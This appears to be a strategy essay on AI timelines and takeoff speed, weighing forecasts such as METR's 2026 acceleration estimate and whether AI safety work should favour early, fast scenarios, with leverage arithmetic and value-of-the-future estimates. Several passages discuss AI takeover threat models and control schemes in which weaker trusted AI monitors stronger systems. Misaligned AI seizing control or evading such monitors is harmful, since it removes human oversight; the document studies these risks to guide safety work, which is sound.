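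Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its arrival dates, and thought that how to model takeoff mattered more at that point than better estimates of the inputs. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Partly for this reason, Lifland raised the chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, but the chance within one year only from 26% to 30%. Faster hardware progress thus mainly shortens takeoffs that would otherwise be long, which are more common in worlds where advanced AI arrives late. Including this effect would probably weaken the link between early arrival and fast takeoff.

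### Time to train the next system

In the December model, a discovery could immediately help AI make the next one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added training time in August, which matters most when doublings are short. In the illustration above with *b* at 0.7, the fifth doubling lasts 1.4 months. If training takes three months, the company can't benefit from each discovery before the next one is due. With *b* at 1.2, doublings last more than six months, so the same delay has relatively little effect. Early worlds contain a larger share of the low-*b* simulations, so retraining time should eliminate more of their very short takeoffs. This narrows the difference between early and late worlds in how many takeoffs last a few months, but has less effect on how many last one to three years.

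Halstead also made adjustments by hand, setting a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and expert-dominating AI in a quarter of simulations, to allow for steps in real research that the model might be missing. To allow for automated chip production, Halstead set a maximum too, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. These limits were the same whether takeoff began early or late, so they too would weaken the link.

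The revision also changed how the group estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive, giving most weight to the growing speed-up that AI provides to programmers. Halstead put the chance of its arrival at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

### What changed in November 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speed to appear within a year. Eleven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided some, based on unusual access to the company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's AI progress at about twice the historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

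Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues all now expect one in 2027, and their probabilities for expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

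In one of their methods, evidence that AI is speeding up research makes the forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher earlier and the predicted progress towards it faster. They left the existing model unchanged and kept only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027, whereas simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The model's date is earlier because AI in simulations with such a large speed-up usually has good research taste already, and because further automation keeps accelerating progress.

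When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than the model's usual growth on the way to 1.7. The speed-up's growth rate therefore matters as much as its size, and it is harder to measure because it takes at least two reliable estimates.

The filtered result also depends on simulations of an event that had less than a 4% chance under the model. Since the event happened, the world may be unusual, or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered several possible errors but reached no strong conclusions. If the model's structure is wrong, the few simulations that match one observation are not a safe guide to what happens next.

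Outsiders can't check much of the evidence either. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways.

If METR's estimate of 1.7 is right, takeoff may already have begun. Davidson guessed that at the start of takeoff, when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be making AI research progress about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The comparison is loose, because METR studied one company and Davidson's milestone concerns the whole economy. If it holds, little preparation time is left, and the arrival date depends almost entirely on how long takeoff lasts, so the two can't be forecast separately.

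In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged, based on METR's report, that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

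Whether the acceleration will compound is in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, not the step from a superhuman AI researcher to expert-dominating AI. People with long timelines often think this step depends on collecting data in fields outside AI research, which could be slow however good the researcher is. Tadepalli also thought extra computing power for experiments had probably contributed to the acceleration. If so, less of it came from AI's own work, and there is less reason to expect it to compound.

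In a variant of the group's model, the arrival date depends heavily on how fast AI improves at skills that are hard to check. The variant comes from *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that separates two kinds of research taste. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at large scale, which AI can practice because the large run supplies an answer. The second is judging whether a better score means a better system in real use, which is harder to measure and easier to game. If both improve equally fast, expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027, close to the July 2027 that the post gives as AI Futures Project's median. If the second improves at a sixth of the speed of the first, it arrives 20 months later, in February 2029, and nearly all of the delay is extra adjustment time.

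Another objection is to the measurements behind the original model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's task lengths with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. This is strong evidence against dating the Automated Coder by task length alone, but weaker evidence against the November forecasts, which rest mostly on estimates of how much AI is speeding up research.

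The recent record still favors taking early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, while leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But these forecasts were about what AI could do by a given date, and getting them right does not make anyone right about how fast a later takeoff will be.

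### Forecasts of dates and forecasts of speed

Several other forecasts came soon after METR's report. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median arrival date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 without efforts to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gave somewhat less than a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had earlier argued for slow takeoff, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months.

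Other forecasters spread their estimates much more widely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has given a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within 2.5 years and a 50% chance that it will be within five. The philosopher Toby Ord has a median of 2038 for advanced AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Both forecasts came before the November news.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | What it implies about takeoff speed |
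|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Advanced AI | Median 2038; 80% range 3 to 100 years | Nothing; date only |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 | Nothing; date only |
| Halstead, August | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Each simulated date comes with its own takeoff length |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Simulations that match recent data give date and speed together |
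| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Expects stronger AI soon afterwards; no odds |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 | No separate odds for speed |
| ronbodkin | Expert-dominating AI | February 2029 | The same assumptions set date and speed |

Estimating the chance of an early-and-fast world from a forecast of dates also requires an estimate of takeoff speed. In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year. If speed is independent of date, combining this with Greenblatt's 25% chance of early arrival gives a 7.5% chance of an early-and-fast world. If early arrival doubles the chance of a fast takeoff, in line with the rise from 17% to 35%, the result is 15%. Ord's range implies about a 10% chance of arrival within three years, which gives 3% without the link and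 6% with it. These figures are only a rough guide because they mix milestones, but choosing between Ord's dates and Greenblatt's changes the result slightly more than including the link does.

The link also matters less as early arrival becomes more likely. If the overall chance of a fast takeoff is 30%, someone who gives early arrival a 10% chance can consistently believe that the chance of a fast takeoff is 60% in early worlds. Someone who gives early arrival an 80% chance can't, because early worlds alone would then contribute 48 percentage points to the overall chance. For those who accept the November forecasts, early worlds make up most of the probability, so the overall odds of a fast takeoff are close to the odds in early worlds.

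## Arguments for and against giving early, fast scenarios extra weight

How much effort an early-and-fast world deserves depends on both its probability and its leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if that world turns out to be the real one. The expected benefit is probability times leverage. Suppose one world has a 20% chance and another has an 80% chance, and a year of research does three times as much good in the first. Aiming the year at the first world is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and aiming it at the second is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The higher leverage strengthens the case for the less likely world, but the other is still the better target. If the year did five times as much good in the less likely world, aiming it there would be worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, which would make that world the better target.

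Most arguments for giving early worlds extra weight are about early arrival alone. Some get stronger if early arrival also means a fast takeoff, while others get weaker or reverse.

### The logistic success curve

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. It is a fictional conversation about a startup whose founder neglects the security of its trading drones. An investor hopes that good advice could raise the project's chance of success from 0% to 10%. The security expert replies that effort usually multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds are a million to one against, advice that improves them fivefold leaves them at 200,000 to one, which still rounds to a 0% chance. Effort has more leverage on a project with a 15% chance, since the same fivefold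 improvement in its odds would raise the chance to 47%.

A logistic curve describes this relation. If *p* is the chance of success and *x* measures how favorable the situation is, then:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *x* is the logarithm of the odds, so each equal step in *x* multiplies the odds by the same factor. The curve is nearly flat where success is almost impossible or almost certain, and steepest at 50%. Its slope is *p*(1 − *p*), so the gain from a little more effort is proportional to that product.

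| Chance of success before the extra work | *p*(1 − *p*) | Gain from improving the odds by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.4 points |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.5 points |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.4 points |

The curve's shape is an assumption. It would hold if safety research had to reach some threshold of quality, and uncertainty about its eventual quality followed a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. Work that raises the expected quality would then add the same amount to *x* wherever the threshold was. Other S-shaped curves would give different figures, but the largest gains would still be somewhere in the middle.

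Suppose the good done by a given amount of work is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems permanently take control from humanity. If *p* is 80% in a later world with a slower takeoff, and early arrival and fast takeoff together lower it to 50%, *p*(1 − *p*) rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and the same work does 56% more good. If *p* is only 50% in the later world and 5% in the early, fast one, *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475 and the same work does less than a fifth as much good. When *p* is 80% in the later world, work does more good in the early, fast world if *p* there is between 20% and 80%, and less if it is below 20%.

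Leverage also depends on how far a piece of work moves the odds and on how good the future is if things go well:

leverage = change in *x* × *p*(1 − *p*) × value of success

Neglectedness and predictability affect the first factor, the level of risk determines the second, and the quality of the future determines the third.

### How many people are working on the problem

Ryan Greenblatt thinks most people working on AI risk should focus on short timelines, partly because those scenarios are neglected. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. If AGI comes soon, that number has little time to grow. If it takes 15 years, many more people will join, and governments will probably spend much more. Each person will then add less, because others will already have taken the most promising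 ideas. Oscar Delaney, who has laid out both sides, adds that most of the world does not take a near-term takeoff very seriously, so the few who do have unusual influence.

A fast takeoff makes this argument stronger. When takeoff is slow, legislators, scientists from other fields and the wider public can see what AI is doing and join the work after takeoff starts. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that later arrival would bring a slower takeoff, which would give institutions more time to mobilize and make them more likely to deal with takeover risk without help from today's specialists. In an early, fast world, few people join before takeoff and few can join during it, so those who already know the subject must do a larger share of the work.

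However, counting only people may overstate how neglected such a world would be. *Success without dignity* (Karnofsky, 2023) suggests that only months might separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI, but that human-level systems could do a great deal of safety work in that time. If they did most of it, human researchers would contribute a small share of the total even in a fast takeoff. The researchers' earlier work would then matter mainly by influencing what the AI systems researched and how people checked the results.

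The logistic curve also limits the argument. The usual reason for favoring neglected problems is that each contribution makes the next one worth less, but on this curve that is true only when the chance of success is above 50%. Below 50%, other people's work moves the world towards the steep part of the curve and makes each contribution worth more. Work in a world with a 5% chance of success might still be valuable if governments could later raise that chance to 40%, because their work would add to it. A fast takeoff prevents governments from joining, so the early work may achieve little.

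A smaller workforce can make up for worse odds of success only if it is much smaller. Suppose each person's work changes the log-odds of success in inverse proportion to the number of people working. If the chance of success is 5% instead of 50%, the workforce must be less than a fifth as large for one person to have the same leverage.

Whether early worlds are neglected also depends on whose effort one counts. Toby Ord thinks that governments and civil society should prepare more for early arrival, but that people who already specialize in AI risk may be giving too little attention to late arrival. Participants in a 2020 online discussion of influence under short and long timelines noted that very late worlds could be neglected too. If AI disappoints people for decades, they may see those who warned about it as false prophets, and researchers may leave the field.

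### Whether higher risk means higher leverage

Greenblatt also argues that short timelines are riskier and that most kinds of work do more good in riskier worlds. He notes that this depends on his views about the level of risk and which kinds of work are best.

Much of the extra risk comes from takeoff speed. Forethought argues that the most workable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to control stronger ones. The weaker systems can monitor the stronger ones, help train them, protect important computers from attack and contribute to safety research. If capabilities grow quickly, the strongest systems may be far ahead of any that people have had time to test and trust. Early arrival with a slow takeoff would avoid much of this risk, so the argument that early arrival is dangerous partly depends on its link to fast takeoff.

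Early arrival could also make AI safer, because developers would probably still use methods like today's. Current systems learn first from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of what people value. Forethought says human goals would be much harder to teach to a system that learned from scratch to win strategy games. In 2023 Karnofsky also found the shortest path to transformative AI relatively reassuring, because models then learned mostly from text and received very little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for its results. He expected the situation to become less reassuring, and developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning. A fast takeoff weakens the argument further, because AI that does its own research could replace today's methods within months.

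Delaney gives a version of the risk argument for people who think a catastrophe is unlikely overall. For them, much of the danger may lie in unusually early worlds. Suppose early-and-fast worlds have a 20% chance of occurring and a 40% risk of takeover, while all other worlds carry a 5% risk. The early-and-fast worlds then contribute 8 percentage points of takeover risk and the others contribute 4, so the early-and-fast worlds account for two thirds of the total.

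Pessimists may reach the opposite conclusion even if they agree that early worlds are riskier. The table uses invented estimates and shows only the effect of *p*(1 − *p*).

| Planner's general outlook | Chance of avoiding takeover, early and fast | Chance of avoiding takeover, later and slower | Leverage in the early world compared with the later one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 60% | 95% | 5.1 times as high |
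| In between | 50% | 80% | 1.6 times as high |
| Pessimistic | 5% | 50% | 0.19 times as high |

Moderate differences in risk barely change leverage when the risk is near 50%. Someone who puts takeover risk at 60% with early arrival and 45% with late arrival gets a leverage of 0.24 for the early world and 0.2475 for the late one. The risk argument therefore works only if the early world is much riskier than the late one and the late one is fairly safe.

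### Knowing what to prepare for

Greenblatt and Delaney both argue that people can aim their work better at a world that resembles the present one. If AGI comes in 2028, the leading companies, the main training methods and the US president will probably be the ones people already know. Ord points out that by 2035 China may have overtaken the West in making chips, widespread unemployment may have changed public opinion about AI, and a financial bust may have ruined the companies that lead today. Even the transformer design is only nine years old. Many safety researchers think most early alignment work will prove of little use because the people who did it knew so little about what advanced AI would be like.

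Early arrival also makes it easier to know whom to persuade. Participants in the 2020 discussion said that if AGI came soon, they could guess which projects would build it, and some participants already worked at those projects. If it came later, a less sympathetic company or a national government might be in charge. Forethought makes the same argument and adds that outsiders would probably have less access to a government project, even after years of building political connections.

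A fast takeoff preserves only part of this advantage, because it packs a great deal of AI progress into little calendar time. Laws, governments and company managements change mostly with calendar time, so they would still be familiar, but by the end of a one-year takeoff AI systems could be as unfamiliar as ones that would otherwise have taken decades to develop. A planner may know which managers will make the hard decisions without knowing what their systems will be able to do. Rapid progress also leaves fewer chances for a small accident to alert people before a large one, and some plans rely on small accidents to persuade governments to act.

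Greenblatt also argues that people tend to picture near events in practical detail and distant ones in abstract terms, and he expects detailed thinking to help them avoid some mistakes. The expert in MIRI's dialogue gives a reason why it might. A startup's business plan always turns out to be wrong, but writing it down shows which assumptions to test and which results should raise an alarm. A company preparing for a fast takeoff could likewise work out in advance who may halt a training run, on what evidence and how quickly. This planning is worth more when takeoff is fast, because in a slow takeoff the company could settle more of these details along the way.

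A vivid, detailed story about the next two years can also seem more likely than it is, especially to someone who has spent months preparing for it. A planner who raises both the probability and the leverage of a scenario because it is easy to imagine counts the same impression twice. Greenblatt's point is only about leverage, and the benefit he describes is real only if it leads to better work.

### Whether the work carries over to later worlds

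Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to be fairly useful, and to do little harm, if timelines turn out to be long. He thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones. Research on supervising AI systems, domestic regulation and safety rules inside AI companies could help whether AGI takes two years or fifteen. Recruiting school students or negotiating a large international inspection system helps only if there is enough time. Forethought agrees that direct work on early scenarios builds a research community that can turn to other problems later.

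Research aimed at the early world has a higher expected benefit if it also helps in other worlds, even though its leverage in the early world stays the same. In the example with a 20% world and an 80% world, a year of research aimed at the first was worth 0.6. If that research also does half as much good in the second world as research aimed there, it gains another 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Its total of 1.0 is more than the 0.8 from research that helps only in the likelier world. Doing just over a quarter as much good there would have been enough to change the order.

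If early arrival goes with fast takeoff, a planner has to ask whether work for that scenario would still be useful at a different takeoff speed as well as a different date. Measures that are ready before takeoff begins would still be useful in a late, fast takeoff, which Kokotajlo thinks possible. Emergency rules that need little information would be less useful in a late, slow takeoff, because governments could write better ones as they learned more. Research tied to today's training methods may be of little use in either case if developers switch methods.

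Work on early scenarios can also do harm in later ones. AI companies can use similar reasoning to argue that if AGI is coming soon anyway, a careful developer should get to the frontier and try to build it safely, but doing so speeds up AI development. Ord warns that people who expect a long wait should be less willing to compromise their values to please those now in power, and less willing to say things that will discredit them if AI arrives late. A loss of credibility in 2030 hardly matters if takeoff comes in 2028 and is over in a year, but if it comes in 2040, advisers may need the trust they lost by warning too confidently that it would come early.

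### Worlds that may be too far gone

The main argument against extra weight is that nothing people do may prevent catastrophe in some early, fast worlds. In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a talk on AI governance, Garfinkel describes three kinds of scenario: bumper, where things go well whatever people do; waterfall, where things go badly whatever people do; and tightrope, where protection is difficult but possible. Garfinkel concludes that people who work to reduce catastrophic risk should mostly act as if they are in a tightrope scenario.

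Which kind of world this is depends partly on how much protection safety requires. Some of the measures Garfinkel lists, such as licensing AI developers or agreeing on international limits with close monitoring, usually take years. If they are necessary and takeoff leaves only months, a world that would have been a tightrope becomes a waterfall. Suppose a company builds AGI next year and expects less careful competitors to release dangerous systems within weeks. A few people in senior positions might still affect what happens, but almost nobody else could. A fast takeoff can therefore raise leverage for a handful of people while reducing it for most others.

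Delaney suggests that for people who think an AI catastrophe is very likely, effort aimed at long timelines may do the most good even if short ones are more probable, because they might expect timelines to have been long if humanity does survive. This applies the card players' idea of playing to your "outs", the cards that could still win you a losing game. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* adds that one has to identify a real out before playing to it, and suggests spending much of the time looking for outs, such as alignment strategies that might work or governance strategies that could give people more time.

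The same reasoning can also support work on early worlds. Suppose a planner is 80% sure that a fast takeoff leaves only a 5% chance of success, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the true figure is 50%. Average leverage is then:

0.8 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.088

The leverage of 0.088 is almost twice what it would be if the chance were known to be 5%, and more than half of it comes from the less likely, hopeful case of even odds. Such a planner should choose work that would help if the odds turned out to be even, without having to believe that they are. But 0.088 is only a little over half the leverage of a later world with an 80% chance. To match that world, the planner would need to give the hopeful case a probability of about 56%.

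Looking for hopeful cases can lead to wishful planning. A plan that works only if three independent conditions hold, each with a 20% chance, applies in fewer than 1% of cases. People who feel there must be some way out may lose track of how many such conditions they have added. Yudkowsky has suggested thinking of the goal as dying with dignity. *Don't die with dignity* interprets this framing as a way to stay motivated and avoid common reasoning errors when the odds are terrible. His measure of progress is the logarithm of the odds, so doubling very poor odds counts as much as doubling even ones. That may help people keep working in a bad situation, but it is the wrong measure for choosing between worlds, because doubling the odds adds about 4.5 percentage points to a 5% chance and nearly 17 points to a 50% chance.

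Karnofsky is less pessimistic, putting the chance of avoiding takeover above 10% even if the fields devoted to the problem barely grow and make no surprising discoveries. Developers might train some AI systems to find dangers in others, test models intensively for bad behavior, or find ways to train on what happens inside models, and any of these might work well enough on roughly human-level systems. People could then use many safe systems to study the next generation, produce convincing evidence of danger, or strengthen computer security. He thinks every small improvement helps, including good communication with regulators and the public.

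He considers three objections: that AI could quickly become much more powerful than its supervisors, that even human-level AI may need ambitious goals of its own, and that a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them. He thinks each is plausible but less than 50% likely. If each independently had a 40% chance of being right, there would be a 22% chance that all three were wrong. That chance alone puts the world above the flat part of the curve, and a correct objection would make takeover more likely without making it certain.

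The reply is weakest for the fastest takeoffs, because they shorten the period it relies on, when AI is about as capable as people and most copies of it are safe. A two-year takeoff could still allow much of this work, especially if AI does it quickly. A takeoff from human level to vastly superhuman in a few weeks makes the first objection true by definition and leaves little time to use the safe systems. "Early and fast" scenarios therefore differ greatly in leverage, and planners should not give them all the same extra weight.

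### Work to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover

A future without AI takeover could still turn out badly. A few people could use AI to seize power, AI-made propaganda could damage the public's ability to reason, or societies could commit themselves permanently to values that they chose in a hurry. Forethought therefore separates two kinds of benefit:

benefit of preventing takeover = reduction in risk × value of a future without takeover

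benefit of improving the future = increase in its value × chance of avoiding takeover

The second benefit is proportional to *p*, the chance of avoiding takeover, rather than to *p*(1 − *p*), so higher takeover risk always makes this work less valuable. If the link lowers *p* from 80% to 50%, a given improvement in the future is worth 37.5% less, though work to prevent takeover does 56% more good. If the link lowers *p* from 50% to 5%, a given improvement is worth only a tenth as much.

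Takeoff speed also affects how much people can improve the future, but the effect could go either way. A slower takeoff gives people more warning and more time to use human-level AI to understand problems and design solutions. Forethought expects such warning to help most with dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as engineered pandemics, and least with gradual damage to people's values. But a fast takeoff may make it easier for one group to seize power. If good safeguards could make a likely seizure of power unlikely, work on them might have high leverage in a fast takeoff, for the same reason as work on takeover. Forethought was unsure whether there is more room to improve the future with early or late arrival, and favored late-arrival scenarios for this work mainly because survival is more likely in them.

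The value of preventing takeover also depends on how good the future would be without it. Later arrival gives philosophy, science and government more time to improve. But it also raises the chance that China or another authoritarian state leads AI development, and it exposes the world to more years of possible war and pandemics before superintelligence could help prevent them. Forethought tentatively judged that the future would be most valuable if advanced AI arrived around 2035, and 30% to 50% more valuable than if it arrived by 2027. In the case where the chance of avoiding takeover falls from 80% to 50%, this difference would offset most of the 56% gain in leverage.

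Greenblatt finds this the most persuasive counterargument to focusing on short timelines. He thinks it holds only if a large share of the work should go to making the future better and such work has more leverage when timelines are long. He does not currently accept either claim, but is very uncertain about both.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Some arguments about extra weight concern how probable early scenarios are, rather than how much leverage people would have in them. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* argues that AGI is not very likely to come very soon, so people should also work on ways to save humanity if it takes 20 or 50 years. Someone could accept this conclusion and still think that each early world has higher leverage than each late one, or could reject it because of the November 2026 forecasts without changing their views about leverage.

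Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree mainly about facts. Both want to prevent a takeover and use the same curve, but they place the world at different points on it. Their answers depend on whether methods that work on human-level AI keep working on stronger systems, how long AI stays near human level, and how well defenders with many safe systems could contain a few dangerous ones. Experiments can give some evidence on the first and third before takeoff. For example, researchers can check how well a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and how quickly supervision gets worse as the gap between them grows. But nobody can measure *p* directly, and people who agree about every such experiment may still disagree about whether *p* is 5% or 50%.

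Other factual questions include whether outsiders could mobilize in time, how much of the work would carry over, and how likely an authoritarian state would be to lead AI development in 2045. How bad such a future would be is partly a question of values, because people disagree about what makes a society good.

The choice between preventing takeover and improving the future depends more heavily on values. Making a typical future without takeover perfect would add only a ninth to its value if it already achieved nine tenths of what is possible, but would multiply its value by ten if it achieved one tenth. Forethought assumes in its estimates that nearly all the expected value comes from futures close to the best possible. Someone who cares mostly about whether people alive today survive would see much less to gain from improving the future, and would put more effort into preventing takeover.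 If two planners agreed that the chance of avoiding takeover was 50% in an early, fast world and 80% in a later one, the planner working to prevent takeover would therefore have reason to favor the early world, while the planner working to improve the future would have reason to favor the later one.

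## Estimates of what effort is worth under early, middle and late arrival

How strongly those two planners should favor different worlds depends on quantities nobody can measure, but Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill have estimated some of them. In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, they compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. They set aside how likely each date is and considered how much good people could do if it proved correct. They called the note rough and warned that they had less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

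### A takeoff speed for each date

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading US companies very probably develops the decisive systems. Few governments, and few industries outside software, have adopted much AI, and no binding international agreement covers the most advanced systems. AI safety organizations have plenty of money, thanks to investments in AI companies, but takeoff begins before they can spend most of it well.

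By 2035, people have had about a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as that of early 2026. The United States probably still leads, perhaps through different companies or a government project, but China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. AI safety researchers have had almost two more decades to learn, though they may have few good uses for their money if the field is crowded or development has moved to China.

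Taylor and MacAskill also expect takeoff to be slower the later it begins. One reason is the order in which AI will probably automate the feedback loops. The other, which resembles Davidson's argument about the compute requirement, is that if each improvement in AI is harder to make, takeoff will both start later and take longer. They don't estimate how strongly timing and speed are linked, and they have no scenario for the late, fast takeoff that Kokotajlo thinks possible. Anyone who doubts the link would have to adjust Taylor and MacAskill's figures before using them.

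Some kinds of work suit only one of these worlds. Taylor and MacAskill think that investing in the leading AI companies is most useful if arrival is early, since a later slump or a new rival could wipe out the gains. Supporting candidates for junior political office is more useful if arrival is late, because the winners need time to reach more powerful positions. Building AI safety research in China is also more useful if arrival is later, because it takes a long time and China's attitude to safety matters more in those scenarios.

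### Four factors in the value of the future

Taylor and MacAskill value a future under AI takeover at zero. Some work both lowers the risk of takeover and raises the value of a future without it. Suppose a project raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 60% to 62% and that value from 0.21 to 0.22. The lower risk is worth 0.02 × 0.21 = 0.0042, and the better future is worth 0.62 × 0.01 = 0.0062, for a total gain of 0.0104.

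To estimate the value of a future without takeover, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all of it comes from futures close to the best achievable one. They then list four failures that would each make such a future very unlikely:

- Fewer than 20 people gain control of approximately all the world's resources.
- A catastrophe other than a takeover, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic, causes human extinction or leaves the survivors less democratic or more narrow-minded.
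- Too few people have values that would lead to a near-best future even after careful reflection.
- People reflect badly or fail to strike good bargains. They might lock in their values too early, suppress important ideas, or use threats instead of trading with groups that want different things.

Each chance in the table below assumes that the world has avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above. Multiplying down a column therefore gives the value of the future, where 1 is the best achievable. Taylor and MacAskill had no strong opinion on whether the remaining chance of a near-best future varies by date, so they set it to 1 throughout.

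| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16.0%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
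| **Value of the future (recalculated)** | 0.210, 0.275, 0.157 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.042 |

Taylor's factors for 2027 multiply to 0.21 (0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50). Her factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, but the published figure is 0.14. With the correct product, she values the 2035 future about 1.75 times as highly as the 2045 one, instead of 1.93 times. MacAskill's ratio for those dates is about 1.6. The 2035 future is worth 1.31 times as much as the 2027 one on Taylor's factors and 1.56 times as much on MacAskill's.

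Taylor and MacAskill disagree much more about how good the future will be than about how the dates compare. MacAskill's estimates are a fifth to a quarter of Taylor's, mainly because he thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to have power. He gives some weight to the view that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, have good enough values. His pessimism applies to all three dates, so it mostly cancels out when he compares them.

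They also rate 2045 below 2035 for different reasons. Taylor's estimates drop most for reflection and bargaining, because she worries that AI will change people's values in ways they would not endorse. MacAskill's drop most for the chance of empowering people with good enough values, which he thinks is much lower if China gains a decisive lead. Their agreement on the ranking is therefore weaker evidence than if they shared the same reasoning.

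Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason early arrival lowers the value of the future. But that factor alone makes the 2035 future only 5% more valuable than the 2027 one in Taylor's estimates, and 8% in MacAskill's. The factor for values and the factor for reflection and bargaining each contribute more. This is partly because the values factor covers less extreme concentration. If 100 people hold nearly all the power, that does not count as extreme concentration, but it lowers the chance that some of those in power have good enough values.

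### Where takeoff speed enters the estimates

A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and more help from human-level AI. Taylor and MacAskill use this or similar reasoning in several parts of the note.

| Part of the estimate | What a faster takeoff does | Dates this favors |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | Makes a coup more likely, and makes it easier for one country or company to get far ahead | Later |
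| War | May let one side win before its rival considers fighting, but leaves less time for treaties | Unclear |
| Good enough values | Concentrates power in fewer hands, even if not in fewer than 20 people's | Later |
| Reflection and bargaining | Means that a society that came through the earlier dangers was probably more capable | Earlier |
| Chance of avoiding takeover | Lowers it, because trusted AI falls behind the strongest systems and people have less time to react | Later, for work on improving the future |
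| Possible reduction in takeover risk | Leaves more risk to reduce and gives governments less time to step in | Earlier |
| Usefulness of money | Shortens the period in which funders can hire human-level AI researchers | Later |

The fourth row follows from the order of the calculation. Taylor's estimate of the chance of good reflection assumes that the world has already avoided takeover, tyranny and war. Avoiding them is harder in a fast takeoff, so a society that managed it has shown more competence than one that had years to adjust. This partly offsets the other advantages of a slow takeoff.

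Taylor gives enough detail about concentration of power to test the influence of speed. She starts with the chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower every rival. For 2027 she puts this at 85% for the United States and 10% for China. She then estimates a 22% risk of a coup in the United States if it has that advantage, and about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if China has it. The chance of avoiding extreme concentration is then:

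1 − (0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 0.76

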